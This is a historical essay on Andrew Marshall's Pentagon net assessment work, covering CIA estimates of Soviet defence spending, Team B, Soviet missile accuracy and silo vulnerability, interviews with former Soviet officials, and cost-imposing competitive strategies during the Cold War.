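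Noren writes that senior people in the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted the new estimate because it arrived just as Reagan's military build-up was gathering momentum. According to a press report in the Reagan Library, Weinberger had cited the growth of Soviet spending to justify large increases in the American budget, and for 1984 he was asking for $274 billion, a rise of 10% after inflation. One intelligence specialist told the reporter that the implications were so political that it was "dangerous to even talk about" them. A later CIA draft, which the agency never issued, argued that the slower growth had probably been part of the Soviet plan for 1976 to 1980.

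Resistance of this kind was predictable, because people who used the estimates to justify a budget had reason to defend them even if they had not produced them. Becker had already noted in *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure* (1980) that the figures influenced how much the United States spent on its own forces. *Soviet Defense Spending* (1998), a history of the estimates by the former CIA analysts Firth and Noren, places them in the middle of the annual fight over the defence budget.

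Marshall himself acknowledged an interest. In February 1982 a professor, whose name the CIA removed from the released letter, warned him that the agency might soon have to raise its estimate of the military burden on the Soviet economy again. The professor listed several measures of the burden in 1980, all derived from CIA data or methods. The official method gave 12.4%. If Soviet weapons prices had risen by an unrecorded 4% a year since 1970, the figure would be 18.8%, and other methods gave figures as high as 24.5%. The professor feared that critics would use the confusion to discredit the evidence of a rapid Soviet build-up.

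In *Ruble Estimates of Defense Burden*, Marshall (1982) forwarded the letter to Henry Rowen, who chaired the council that oversaw national estimates. Marshall wrote that a jump from about 15% to about 20% would need explaining, or people might question the whole enterprise. He added that Defense had "a great stake in the continued production and repute of these estimates". The remark shows that his office relied on the estimates as well as criticizing them. It does not show that he wanted the number to be high, since anyone who relies on a set of figures wants it to be credible.

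The professor suspected that part of the gap between the measures came from weapons the CIA had failed to detect. If so, the higher burden would have meant a stronger enemy, but if the gap came from rising prices, it would have meant the same enemy under more strain. Maurice Ernst, the intelligence officer responsible for economics, thought the professor had misunderstood hidden inflation and misused the calculation. The CIA's finding of flat procurement in 1983 also counts against a hidden build-up, though the agency used the method the professor distrusted.

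### How heavy the burden was

Soviet officials began to give their own figures in the last years of the regime, but these settled very little. In 1989 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported four competing estimates of the share of output going to defence:

- Dmitri Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, said 3%.
- Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said 9%.
- The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said 15–17%.
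- The Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for stronger American defences, said 23–25%.

Yazov's figure was absurd. Gorbachev's was harder to dismiss, because conscripts and weapons were cheap in Soviet prices, and even honest accounts in those prices would have shown the military taking a low share of the economy. The committee had spent years warning of Soviet strength, yet its estimate implied more strain on the Soviet economy than any other.

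Noren's retrospective gives a CIA series in 1982 prices, in which the defense burden falls from 24% in 1951 to 14% in 1959 and then stays between 14% and 16% until 1990. By that measure, the estimate of 6–8% that Marshall attacked in 1975 was about half what it should have been. His own range of 10–20% contains the 14–16% figures, but it was so wide that this is weak evidence of its accuracy. He deserves more credit for seeing that the official number was too low. Because the series comes from the CIA, it cannot be used to confirm that the agency's later work was right.

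Marshall later argued for a much heavier burden, mainly because he thought the agency had overestimated the whole Soviet economy. If military spending is 15% of estimated output but the economy is only two-thirds as large as analysts believed, the burden is 22.5%. If the economy is half as large, the burden is 30%. His reasoning appears in FPRI's *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (2018), which he wrote with Abram Shulsky. They advised analysts to ask what motives the people supplying the data had for distorting it. Soviet factory managers whose bonuses depended on meeting targets all had good reason to exaggerate output, so their errors would not have cancelled out.

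That argument shows which way the figures were probably wrong but not by how much. The fall of the Soviet Union did not reveal reliable accounts either. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, concludes that Soviet concealment left historians without good measures. The true burden may have been well above 16%, but nobody has shown that it was.

Critics have also accused the CIA of missing the Soviet economy's decline altogether, a charge that the historian Marc Trachtenberg questions in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance Cold War* (2018). The agency's reports support him on growth. By 1970 it had found that returns on new Soviet investment were falling sharply, and in 1982 it expected growth of less than 2% a year for the rest of the decade. It was much worse at predicting the political consequences. In July 1984 it judged that economic trouble was unlikely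 to bring widespread unrest, or leaders with significantly different aims abroad, by 1990.

Analysts who look for weaknesses can exaggerate them too. In March 1977 the CIA predicted that Soviet oil production would peak by the early 1980s, at no more than 600 million tons a year, and then fall sharply. Production reached 624 million tons in 1987 and again in 1988. The CIA had identified real problems in the oilfields, but it underestimated Soviet reserves and Moscow's willingness to invest heavily in Siberia. A net assessor who relied on that forecast would have expected the Soviet Union to weaken years before it did.

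### The comprehensive net assessment of 1977

Team B, a panel of outside experts, accused the CIA of underrating Soviet nuclear ambitions. A few months later, in February 1977, President Carter ordered a much broader comparison. His Presidential Review Memorandum 10 called for a review of American strategy and capabilities as a whole. Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the National Security Council staff, ran the net assessment and set up eleven task forces. Six covered regions of the world, and the others covered nuclear forces, technology, economics, intelligence and political institutions.

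The comparison therefore included Soviet weaknesses from the start. Huntington (1977), in *PRM/NSC-10 Comprehensive Net Assessment Interim Report*, described steady growth in Soviet military power but also persistent economic problems, discontent among the Soviet nationalities and an unfavourable population trend. He expected these problems to make the Soviet Union less able to exploit its new strength and less willing to undertake costly ventures abroad. The split with China had also seriously weakened the Soviet alliance system.

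Huntington summarised the findings for Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, before a meeting of senior officials on 7 July. The table combines *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff* (Huntington, 1977) with what the officials agreed.

| Area | Balance in 1977 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Roughly equal | Against the United States, unless planned programs went ahead |
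| Central Europe | Pact forces larger, but neither side could be confident of success | Against NATO, unless planned improvements went ahead |
| Navies and distant operations | United States ahead | Toward the Soviet Union, but not yet a serious challenge |
| Economy | United States well ahead | In America's favour on productivity |
| Diplomacy | United States had many stable partners | Against the United States, especially in Africa and Latin America |

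The assessment was more reassuring than a table of weapons would have been. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, everyone present agreed that military capabilities were roughly equal and that the United States was significantly ahead in most other kinds of power. They thought the U.S. lead in these other areas might be even greater than the assessment indicated. But they also agreed that the Soviets would now be more willing to use military power for political ends.

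The officials regarded economic and technological assets as America's main advantage but thought these gave little direct leverage over Soviet behaviour. At most, they expected to close off some Soviet opportunities abroad and make regions such as the Middle East less vulnerable. A more ambitious argument at the meeting was that American industry could put competitive pressure on the Soviet Union, which might lead Moscow to seek relief through arms control.

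Huntington expected the Joint Chiefs to complain that the assessment was too optimistic about Central Europe and the naval balance. He also expected complaints from parts of the State Department, which considered it too gloomy about Soviet forces and feared that publicity would increase tension. Criticism from both sides suggests that Huntington had not written the assessment to suit one department, though it does not show that the assessment was accurate. The consensus he got was also a weak test of the details. He had advised Brzezinski to steer the meeting away from them because "every specialist will find something wrong in his area".

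The next day many of the same officials discussed the Pentagon's separate study of military strategy. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions and Minutes of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* records Brown saying that the United States could not match the Soviets in building a massive military establishment. Brzezinski thought Congress would not pay for the forces needed to win back lost territory in Europe. Robert Bowie of the CIA suggested relying on better technology instead of larger forces. The United States had an economy about twice as large as the Soviet one and could have afforded to match the Soviets, but it lacked the willingness. Marshall had counted willingness as half of the burden question, and estimates of output could not measure it.

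Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, warned the meeting against overstating the threat. He worried more that an exaggerated threat would require forces so large that any strategy would look unattainable than that the country would spend too much.

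## The rival's own view: the nuclear balance

Marshall expected American and Soviet planners to disagree about who was ahead even if they counted the same missiles. In a 1982 article quoted by Skypek, he argued that Soviet planners probably assumed different scenarios and objectives and used "different measures of effectiveness". Such disagreement matters most for nuclear weapons, because their main purpose is to deter, and whether a government is deterred depends on its own estimate of how a war would go. An American study that predicts a Soviet defeat is therefore little comfort if Soviet planners expect to win, and a study that shows a Soviet advantage is less alarming if nobody in Moscow believes in it.

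This approach had already given Marshall a better picture of Soviet forces. At RAND, he and Joseph Loftus, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, studied how the Soviet military made its choices. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), they found that the German invasion had left Soviet leaders inclined to spend heavily on defending their own airspace and on nuclear weapons for nearby targets. Air defence was a separate, prestigious service, and the Ground Forces, which at first controlled the strategic missiles, cared more about Europe than about America. These priorities help to explain the small ICBM force and the many shorter-range missiles that had surprised American estimators.

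By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was building ICBMs in quantity, and Americans disagreed about why.

### The memorandum of August 1976

American policy relied on assured destruction, the ability to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy so much of Soviet society that no Soviet leader would order one. In a memo of 26 August 1976 on the future of the strategic balance, Marshall argued that Soviet programs would erode this ability. In Skypek's summary, his reasoning went like this:

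1. Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate.
2. Greater accuracy would put American ICBMs at more risk in their silos.
3. As the ICBMs became more vulnerable, the United States would be less able to make a credible threat against the Soviet economy, and so less able to deter.
4. Meanwhile the Soviet Union was protecting the things America threatened. It was sheltering leaders and civilians, dispersing industry, storing grain and building hardened underground facilities.
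5. These measures did not fit the American idea of assured destruction, so Soviet leaders probably did not accept it.

Simple arithmetic shows how estimates of missile accuracy affect estimates of silo vulnerability. Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. If a warhead must land within a distance *r* of a silo to destroy it, and misses follow a bell curve in each direction, it destroys the silo with probability 1 − 2^(−(*r*/CEP)²). In an example where *r* is 300 m, 85% of missiles work, and the attacker sends two warheads at each silo, a CEP of 470 m gives the pair a 37% chance of destroying the silo, and about 625 of 1,000 silos survive. With a CEP of 250 m, the chance rises to 79%, and only about 215 survive. A disagreement of 220 m about accuracy can therefore change whether analysts expect most of the American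 missiles to survive the attack.

The claim that destroying American missile silos would have protected the Soviet economy is much weaker, because the United States also had bombers and missile submarines. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes an American intelligence estimate from December 1980 that those other forces could destroy "more than 70 percent of the Soviet economic value". Losing the ICBMs would have weakened the American threat without removing it.

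People who worried about the silos replied that only the ICBMs were accurate enough to attack Soviet silos, so a president who had lost them could strike back only at cities. The Soviet Union would then use its remaining missiles on American cities, and a president who foresaw this might do nothing. They expected a "window of vulnerability" from the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be accurate enough to threaten the American silos, until the United States fielded its own new missiles later in the decade. They thought Moscow could use the advantage to push for influence abroad even if it never attacked.

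That argument depends on a Soviet leader taking a great risk. A common American claim was that 210 Soviet missiles could destroy about 90% of the American ICBM force. At ten warheads each, those missiles would land 2,100 nuclear warheads on American soil. The Soviet leader would have to bet his country that the president would then hold back.

Marshall's evidence about shelters was also ambiguous, because a government would build them whether it planned to fight a nuclear war or expected to be the victim of one. And shelters weaken deterrence only if the leaders who built them think they would work.

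The memo itself sits in an unpublished collection, so outsiders cannot check how confident Marshall was or when he expected the danger to arrive.

### Team B

Team B, the outside panel that accused the CIA of underrating Soviet ambitions, was at work in the same year. The director of central intelligence had set it up to review the evidence on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the work on objectives. Hines (1995) notes in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* that the panel's own report acknowledged its members' reputation for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Challenging a consensus is useful, but a panel chosen this way was likely to find only errors that understated the threat, and nobody appointed a less sombre panel to look for overstatements.

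In its report on Soviet objectives, finished in December 1976, Team B argued that Soviet leaders regarded nuclear weapons as a means of coercion, to be used or not as the situation required, and wanted as much superiority as they could get. Team B also complained that there had been no serious consideration of this possibility in the national estimates before 1974.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with showing the CIA several bad habits, including mirror-imaging and looking at each Soviet weapons program in isolation. Marshall had been complaining about mirror-imaging for years. Podvig finds that Team B influenced later estimates of Soviet intentions, which described the Soviet goal as being able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

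The evidence that Marshall took part in Team B is thin. Michael Desch, a critic of Marshall's views on nuclear targeting, writes in The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (2014) that Marshall "contributed" to it, but does not say how and cites no evidence. In his memo, written about four months before the panel reported, Marshall shared the panel's belief that Soviet leaders rejected assured destruction, but similar arguments were already in print. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, had published a well-known article in January 1976 about the missiles each side would have left after a first exchange. Unless better evidence turns up, Marshall's office deserves neither credit nor blame for Team B.

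### From the assessments to Presidential Directive 59

The office's influence on American nuclear strategy is easier to trace. Watts told Skypek that its major assessments of 1977 to 1979 heavily shaped how senior Pentagon officials thought about the nuclear balance. The findings that Harold Brown passed to the White House went into Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter approved on 25 July 1980. The directive introduced what officials called a "countervailing" strategy, meant to give the president more limited options in a nuclear war, and explicitly called for targeting the Soviet political and military leadership.

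The reasoning followed Marshall's premise closely. American planners, who had usually asked how many people and factories they needed to threaten, now asked what Soviet leaders cared about most. According to Hines, who interviewed both Marshall and Brown, American intelligence answered that the leaders cared most about their personal power, the structures of the Soviet state and control of Eastern Europe. American missiles would be able to strike at each of these selectively. Officials leaked the essence of the directive so that Moscow would know, although members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, were far down the target list.

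Watts had worked for Marshall and recalled these events in a 2007 email, so his account probably doesn't understate the office's role. The directive also had other sources. Schlesinger had argued publicly for limited nuclear options when he was secretary of defense. He worried that Soviet leaders believed America would use tactical nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe, but not long-range ones. This concern was also about the rival's view, but it had little to do with the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

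### Soviet officials look back

After the Cold War, Marshall's office paid for a check on American assumptions. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, compared American assessments with the recollections of former Soviet officials, working for the defence contractor BDM. Their volume of interviews covers 21 people from the Soviet side and seven Americans, including Marshall, Brown and Schlesinger. The Soviet group included:

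- Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988
- General Andrian Danilevich, who led the writing of the General Staff's three-volume work on strategy
- Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party department that supervised the arms industry
- missile engineers, military analysts and officers of the Strategic Rocket Forces

John Hines, the senior author, had spent about nine years in the American analytical community and began the interviews in Moscow in 1990. He explains in his thesis that he asked everyone the same questions where he could, interviewed them separately and avoided telling them what others had said. At first, though, many officials would meet a foreigner only in a group, and some took three or four years to trust him.

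His main conclusion was that Americans had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underrated how thoroughly nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts a general's memory of a 1972 exercise. Staff officers told the Soviet leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million citizens and destroy 85% of industrial capacity. When they asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button, he trembled and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. A 1968 Defence Ministry study had already found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

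Marshall feared in his memo that shelters and accurate missiles would weaken deterrence, but the interviews suggest that the leaders expected a catastrophe anyway.

Americans had also misinterpreted the size of the arsenal. They tended to assume that Soviet generals ordered the weapons their strategy needed, as American generals were supposed to do. In the interviews, officers and industrial officials described arms ministries that built more than the armed forces had asked for, partly to keep the factories busy. At one point the country was developing 12 ICBMs at once. An analyst who assumed that strategy required all 12 would have concluded that Soviet intentions were sinister.

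### Errors in the other direction

Some American errors had made the Soviet Union look less dangerous than it was. Brown and Garthoff believed that Soviet leaders accepted nuclear parity. But Danilevich and other Soviet officials told Hines that they had tried to gain superiority, so Team B was right on this point.

Soviet strategists gave a reason that Team B's admirers would not have expected. They thought the nuclear balance was never stable, because one side was always pulling ahead, and they felt safe only when they were ahead. They calculated each side's nuclear power from the number, explosive yield and accuracy of its weapons, giving accuracy heavy weight. By their estimate, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. Marshall had been right that the Soviets would use different measures, but those measures made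 the United States look stronger, just as Americans were worrying about their window of vulnerability.

American officials also came to discount the chance that the Soviets would strike pre-emptively if they saw the United States preparing to attack. The Soviet military kept that option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Discounting it may have been the Americans' most dangerous mistake, because a president who thought pre-emption unlikely might have put nuclear forces on alert in a crisis to show firmness.

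Americans also did not appreciate how frightened the Soviets were. Virtually everyone Hines interviewed on the Soviet side said that the United States had seemed to be preparing a first strike. One piece of evidence came from Soviet satellite photographs, which showed American missile silos lightly covered and close to one another and to their launch control centres. The Soviet command reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for use before an attack arrived. Meanwhile, the Americans worried that these same vulnerable silos invited a Soviet attack.

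Directive 59 made this worse. American planners had carefully worked out what Soviet leaders valued and threatened it to deter them, but had thought much less about how those leaders would interpret the plan. Hines reports that the Soviets saw the directive as a policy of killing their leadership in a surprise attack, and that new American missiles in Europe, which could reach command posts with little warning, made the threat seem real. Soviet planners remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941.

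Schlesinger's argument for limited options partly answers this criticism. He said the threat of even a small American strike deterred the Soviets because they did not believe a nuclear war could stay limited. He was probably right about ordinary times, but in a crisis the same fear of all-out war would have given Soviet commanders a reason to fire early.

### How far to trust the interviews

Former officials have obvious reasons to say that they never wanted a nuclear war. Generals also had an old quarrel with the arms industry, and blaming it for the build-up played down their own responsibility. About a third of the interview volume comes from Danilevich, so it relies heavily on his memory and opinions.

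Even careful witnesses could misremember. When Hines placed the American MX missile in the 1970s, Kataev insisted that it dated from the 1960s. Hines could not check such claims against Soviet files, because documents from after 1963 were almost entirely closed to him.

Some of the testimony is more credible because it was embarrassing. Officials who wanted to present the Soviet Union as peaceful had no reason to admit that it had sought superiority. The interviews also largely agree with lectures given at the Soviet General Staff academy between 1973 and 1975, which an Afghan officer copied and later passed to the Americans. Those lectures are free of hindsight, but they only show what instructors taught, which may differ from what the Politburo would have done.

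Marshall was not entirely satisfied with the study he had sponsored. According to Burr and Savranskaya, his September 1995 memo noted that Hines had left BDM before finishing the study, and Marshall was evidently unconvinced that the arms industry had set the level of Soviet forces. His doubt is a little surprising, because he had spent decades telling analysts to look for bureaucratic causes. But he had reason to question the evidence, since several of the witnesses had taken part in the bureaucratic fights they described.

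### Missile accuracy in the Soviet files

Unlike Hines, Pavel Podvig, a researcher at Stanford University, could use documents and notes from the time, which Kataev had kept. These papers, now in the Hoover Institution's archive, record how accurate Soviet missiles were and how well their silos could withstand an attack.

The table compares Podvig's figures with American estimates for the missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. The last two columns use the earlier formula, with the same 300 m radius, 85% reliability and two warheads per silo.

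| Missiles | American estimate of CEP | Soviet figure | Silos destroyed, American figures | Silos destroyed, Soviet figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First versions, deployed from 1974 | 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m | 37–47% | 19–22% |
| Improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m | 72–85% | 43–56% |

The change from 470 m to 400 m followed Team B's criticism. The CIA's original figure already overstated Soviet accuracy, and the panel helped move it further from the truth. Podvig considers this revision minor. The larger error came after October 1977, when the Soviets began testing improved versions of their existing missiles. American analysts had been expecting a new generation in the early 1980s, with a CEP of about 280 m. They apparently thought the improved missiles were that generation, arriving early, and credited them with the forecast accuracy or better.

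According to an American estimate from March 1982, a well-executed Soviet attack could already destroy 75–80% of the silos for Minuteman, the main American ICBM. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Moscow decided only in 1983 to develop its missiles with a circular error probable of 220 m, and they did not enter service until 1988.

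American analysts overrated Soviet silos as well. By some estimates, the silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi), or even 15,000 to 25,000 psi. In 1979 the strongest silos, only 24% of the total, could withstand 1,500 psi, and 41% could withstand no more than 150 psi. In 1978 American intelligence thought that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that about 300 would have survived one in 1979.

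These errors did the most damage when analysts combined them in a net comparison. From about 1976 American intelligence compared the forces that each side would have left after an attack. This measure covered both sides and their interaction, as a net assessor would want. But overrating Soviet accuracy lowered the number of surviving American forces and overrating Soviet silos raised the Soviet number, so the errors compounded. The 1978 estimate projected that by 1988 about 670 Soviet silos would survive an attack, against no more than 17 American ones, a ratio of about 40 to 1.

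### Limits of the archival evidence

For some of his figures, Podvig calculated the CEP by dividing the maximum error that Soviet engineers recorded for a missile by 2.3. If a document used some other definition, the result would be wrong. A plot of where individual warheads landed gives some reassurance, since it shows a CEP of about 400 m for one of the improved missiles without any conversion. But those tests covered about 6,300 km, while a real attack would have had to cover 8,000 to 9,000 km. Errors usually grow with distance, so the missiles may have been less accurate in war than Podvig's figures suggest.

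His attack model is also simple. He assumes that 85% of missiles work and that no incoming warhead destroys another. But when he used the American assumptions about accuracy and yield, the model reproduced the American results, which suggests that the disagreement came from the inputs.

A more serious difficulty is that his data come mainly from the papers of one man, Kataev. Kataev was also a witness for Hines and helped him arrange other interviews, so the two studies are less independent than they look. Some support comes from American intelligence, which in 1985 revised its accuracy estimate for the SS-19, one of the main Soviet ICBMs, from about 220 m to about 390 m. The new figure falls within the range in Kataev's papers.

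Podvig goes further and argues that the Soviet program aimed at surviving an attack and retaliating. Engineers designed missiles to launch within three minutes of a strike on their silos. They tested electronics against radiation from nuclear explosions and spent years on mobile missiles. They also tested a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate, then shelved it in 1980. Podvig thinks a country seeking a first-strike capability probably would not have shelved it.

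This evidence is good but less conclusive than his figures on accuracy. The Soviets revived the guided warhead in 1984, though they never deployed it. A country planning to strike first would also want its remaining missiles to survive retaliation. Hines found that Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, had preferred large numbers and a first strike over better protection, and had delayed the hardening of silos. Americans who saw a first-strike posture in the early 1970s therefore had grounds for doing so, but they wrongly assumed that Grechko's preference was a settled national aim that would outlive him.

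### Doctrine and intention

Marshall's premise suggests asking whether the rival believes in the advantage, and the window of vulnerability failed that test. Air & Space Forces Magazine called the thesis "exclusively Western" and observed that nobody could cite a Soviet authority for it. Soviet silence in print is weak evidence, since published writings could mislead, but the interviews support the same conclusion. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the new MX missiles into the existing Minuteman silos that had caused the alarm.

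Hines had seen a study of doctrine misread in Washington in the early 1980s. Many of his colleagues believed that Soviet officers would use nuclear weapons almost casually in a European war. He argued that those officers were developing better conventional operations, largely so that they could win without provoking a nuclear exchange. He was describing how Soviet forces would fight if war came, but some decision-makers thought he meant that the Soviets were preparing to start a conventional war, which he did not believe.

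Team B and the estimates that followed it made the same leap with nuclear weapons. Soviet officers wrote about fighting a nuclear war and rejected the American theory that both sides should remain vulnerable. Taking those writings seriously corrected a case of mirror-imaging, since some Americans had wrongly assumed that the Soviets would settle for parity. But military planners everywhere write about how to win, and their plans are poor evidence that a government expects to win or wants to try. Marshall had warned in 1966 that an officer's article might be a bid for his service's share of the budget, and the same caution applied to writings on nuclear victory.

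Analysts could have guarded against the error by reading American plans in the same way. Burr and Savranskaya note that the American nuclear war plan consistently included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming. A Soviet analyst who judged American intentions from that plan alone would have concluded that American leaders meant to fight a nuclear war and thought they could come out ahead. Most Americans would have found that conclusion absurd, but many accepted the same conclusion about Soviet leaders.

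## From diagnosis to competition

Critics argue that net assessment starts by assuming a rivalry, so it cannot show whether the rivalry is necessary. This objection is more basic than complaints about bad data or misread doctrine. Practitioners do make that assumption. Skypek, who interviewed several of them, writes that net assessors view relations between states as "inherently competitive rather than inherently cooperative". In *The Last Warrior*, their 2015 biography of Marshall, Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who both worked for him, write that net assessments were meant to show where the United States stood "relative to rivals and adversaries" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *So Long, Yoda*).

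### An endless competition

Marshall set out the assumption in a RAND paper of April 1972, eighteen months before he took over the Pentagon office. In its summary, which survives in German translation as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), he wrote that the United States was in a long strategic arms competition with the Soviet Union, whatever the outcome of the arms control talks then under way. He thought the competition was essentially unavoidable, though treaties could change its character to some extent and America's own conduct could change it more. Elsewhere in the paper he called the competition "for planning purposes, endless".

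Marshall did treat this as a claim to test, and he wanted analysts to study the competition partly to see whether his assumptions held up. But he also proposed developing an argument that the competition was inevitable and explaining it to a wider public, which would make it harder for the people campaigning for that premise to give it up.

Judging everything by relative position can also hide the value of cooperation. If a treaty saved each side $10 billion a year, the gap between their budgets would stay the same. An assessor who looked only at the gap would see no benefit, although both countries would be better off. A net assessor can find room for cooperation, but has to look for it. Marshall's list of likely American goals partly avoids the mistake because it includes interests that the Soviets shared, such as preventing accidental war. He had also noticed the inspection bargain that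 diplomats missed at the 1958 Surprise Attack Conference.

### Competitive strategies

If the rivalry is going to last, the next step is to plan how to do well in it. A competitive strategy sets one's lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses, often to raise the rival's costs. Caspar Weinberger made the idea a major theme of his Pentagon in February 1986. According to *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre 1990), a review written for the Pentagon, Weinberger acted largely on the advice of Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had known Marshall at RAND. Weinberger thus adopted one of Marshall's main ideas, although he had little to do with Marshall's office.

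Planners were to work through at least an American move, the Soviet response and an American counter-response. They looked fifteen to twenty years or more beyond the current defence program. They preferred moves that played on existing Soviet habits, because the response was then easier to predict. One aim was to get the Soviets to spend more on defending themselves and less on forces for attack. Planners could also decide not to compete in some areas.

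The initiative gave Marshall a seat on the steering group that picked candidate strategies, which brought him closer to prescribing remedies than he had wanted to be in 1973. The initiative had little practical effect. One military service told Weinberger's staff that its current budget plan was already "a competitive strategy". The council that Weinberger set up to approve strategies met six times. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman, 2014) quotes Andre's conclusion that no decision about the long-term competition had come out of it.

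### The bombers and Soviet air defence

The favourite example of a successful competitive strategy, the US bomber force, predates the initiative. In January 1966 Robert McNamara argued for buying bombers partly because of the costs they would impose on the Soviet Union. The Soviets went on to field more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft, many useful only for interception.

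Ekman, an Air Force colonel who had worked as a Pentagon cost analyst, compared Weinberger's estimate of the cost to the Soviet Union with his own estimate of the cost to the United States.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure covers | Buying bombers and tanker aircraft, from the B-47 to the B-2 | Surface-to-air missiles |
| Cost | About $128 billion in 1987 dollars | $120 billion |
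| What it leaves out | Upgrades, crews, bases and operations | Interceptors and guns |

The totals are nearly equal. That still favours the United States, because the Soviet economy was about half the size of America's and the same spending took almost twice the share of its output. But instead of the totals, a strategist needs to compare how much Soviet spending the bombers caused with how much the United States spent on bombers beyond what it would have spent anyway.

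Suppose American bombers caused half the Soviet spending, or $60 billion. If all $128 billion of American spending was extra, each American dollar cost the Soviets 47 cents. If the United States would have bought three-quarters of the aircraft anyway, to deter a nuclear attack and to fight other wars, the extra spending was only $32 billion and each extra dollar cost the Soviets about $1.90. The strategy could have been a bad bargain or a very good one, because nobody has measured how much of the Soviet spending the bombers caused or how much of the American spending was extra.

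At RAND, Marshall and Joseph Loftus had identified a Soviet inclination to spend heavily on air defence, which is a reason to doubt that the bombers caused most of the spending. Ekman accepts that the powerful air defence service might have got its money whatever the Americans did. The strategy was meant to exploit this inclination, but the stronger the inclination was, the less encouragement the Soviets needed. Still, even a powerful service needs a threat to justify its budget, and if the United States had scrapped its bombers in 1966, Soviet air defence commanders would have had trouble justifying 10,000 missile systems.

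The dates also don't fit some versions of the story. According to Foreign Policy (2012), Krepinevich and two colleagues credited the B-1 bomber in a 2012 study with forcing the Soviets to invest in air defence "at the expense of offensive capabilities". But President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 in June 1977, and the revived version became operational only in 1986. Weinberger gave the $120 billion figure in January 1987, so the Soviets had spent almost all of that money before the B-1 was operational. They could have been preparing for it, or responding to the older B-52s.

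Carter's 1977 decision is a poor test of whether the B-1 affected Soviet air defence spending. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980) notes that he proposed air-launched cruise missiles in place of the B-1. The Soviets had to defend against those too, so their spending might not have fallen even if the B-1 had mattered. There is also little sign that Soviet offensive forces went short of resources, since the Soviets fielded new and then improved ICBMs during the 1970s.

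Advocates of competitive strategies have acknowledged that the evidence is thin. Marshall said that in every past case he knew of, officials had done "little detailed analysis" because the payoff seemed almost self-evident to them. A 2012 book edited by Thomas Mahnken, who has urged the United States to impose costs on China, says there was still no detailed case study of the bombers and Soviet air defence. Ekman calls the case a "qualified success", which seems generous because nobody has shown what the Soviets would have done otherwise.

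### The security dilemma

Even a competitive strategy that works may make the rivalry more dangerous. Political scientists use the term security dilemma for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe. Applied to competitive strategies, the argument runs as follows:

1. Neither side can be sure what the other intends, so each judges the other partly by its weapons.
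2. A weapon bought for defence may look like preparation for an attack, and the other side may arm in response.
3. A competitive strategist favours the weapons that the rival fears most, because fear is what makes the rival spend.
4. Those weapons are also the ones most likely to convince the rival that an attack is coming.

Weinberger was open about the third step. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) reports that he told Congress the stealth bomber was meant "to exploit the historic Soviet concern with homeland defense".

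A simple model shows what the strategist hopes for. Suppose the Soviets add *s* dollars of military spending for each extra American dollar, and the Americans add *r* dollars for each extra Soviet dollar. If the United States first spends an extra $10 billion, American spending eventually rises by 10/(1 − *rs*) billion dollars and Soviet spending by 10*s*/(1 − *rs*) billion.

| Soviet reaction (*s*) | American reaction (*r*) | Total American increase | Total Soviet increase |
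|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | $10.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | $27.8 billion | $22.2 billion |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | $11.9 billion | $9.5 billion |

If both sides react weakly, the strategy fails because the Soviets spend little. If both react strongly, an arms race follows, and the United States spends nearly three times what it planned. The strategy works only if the Soviets react strongly and the Americans react weakly to what the Soviets then build.

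Soviet defences sometimes alarmed Americans. In his 1976 memo on the strategic balance, Marshall took Soviet shelters and hardened facilities as signs that Soviet leaders rejected assured destruction. If an assessor encourages a rival to spend on defence and then treats its defences as evidence of hostility, the rival will seem more threatening as the strategy succeeds.

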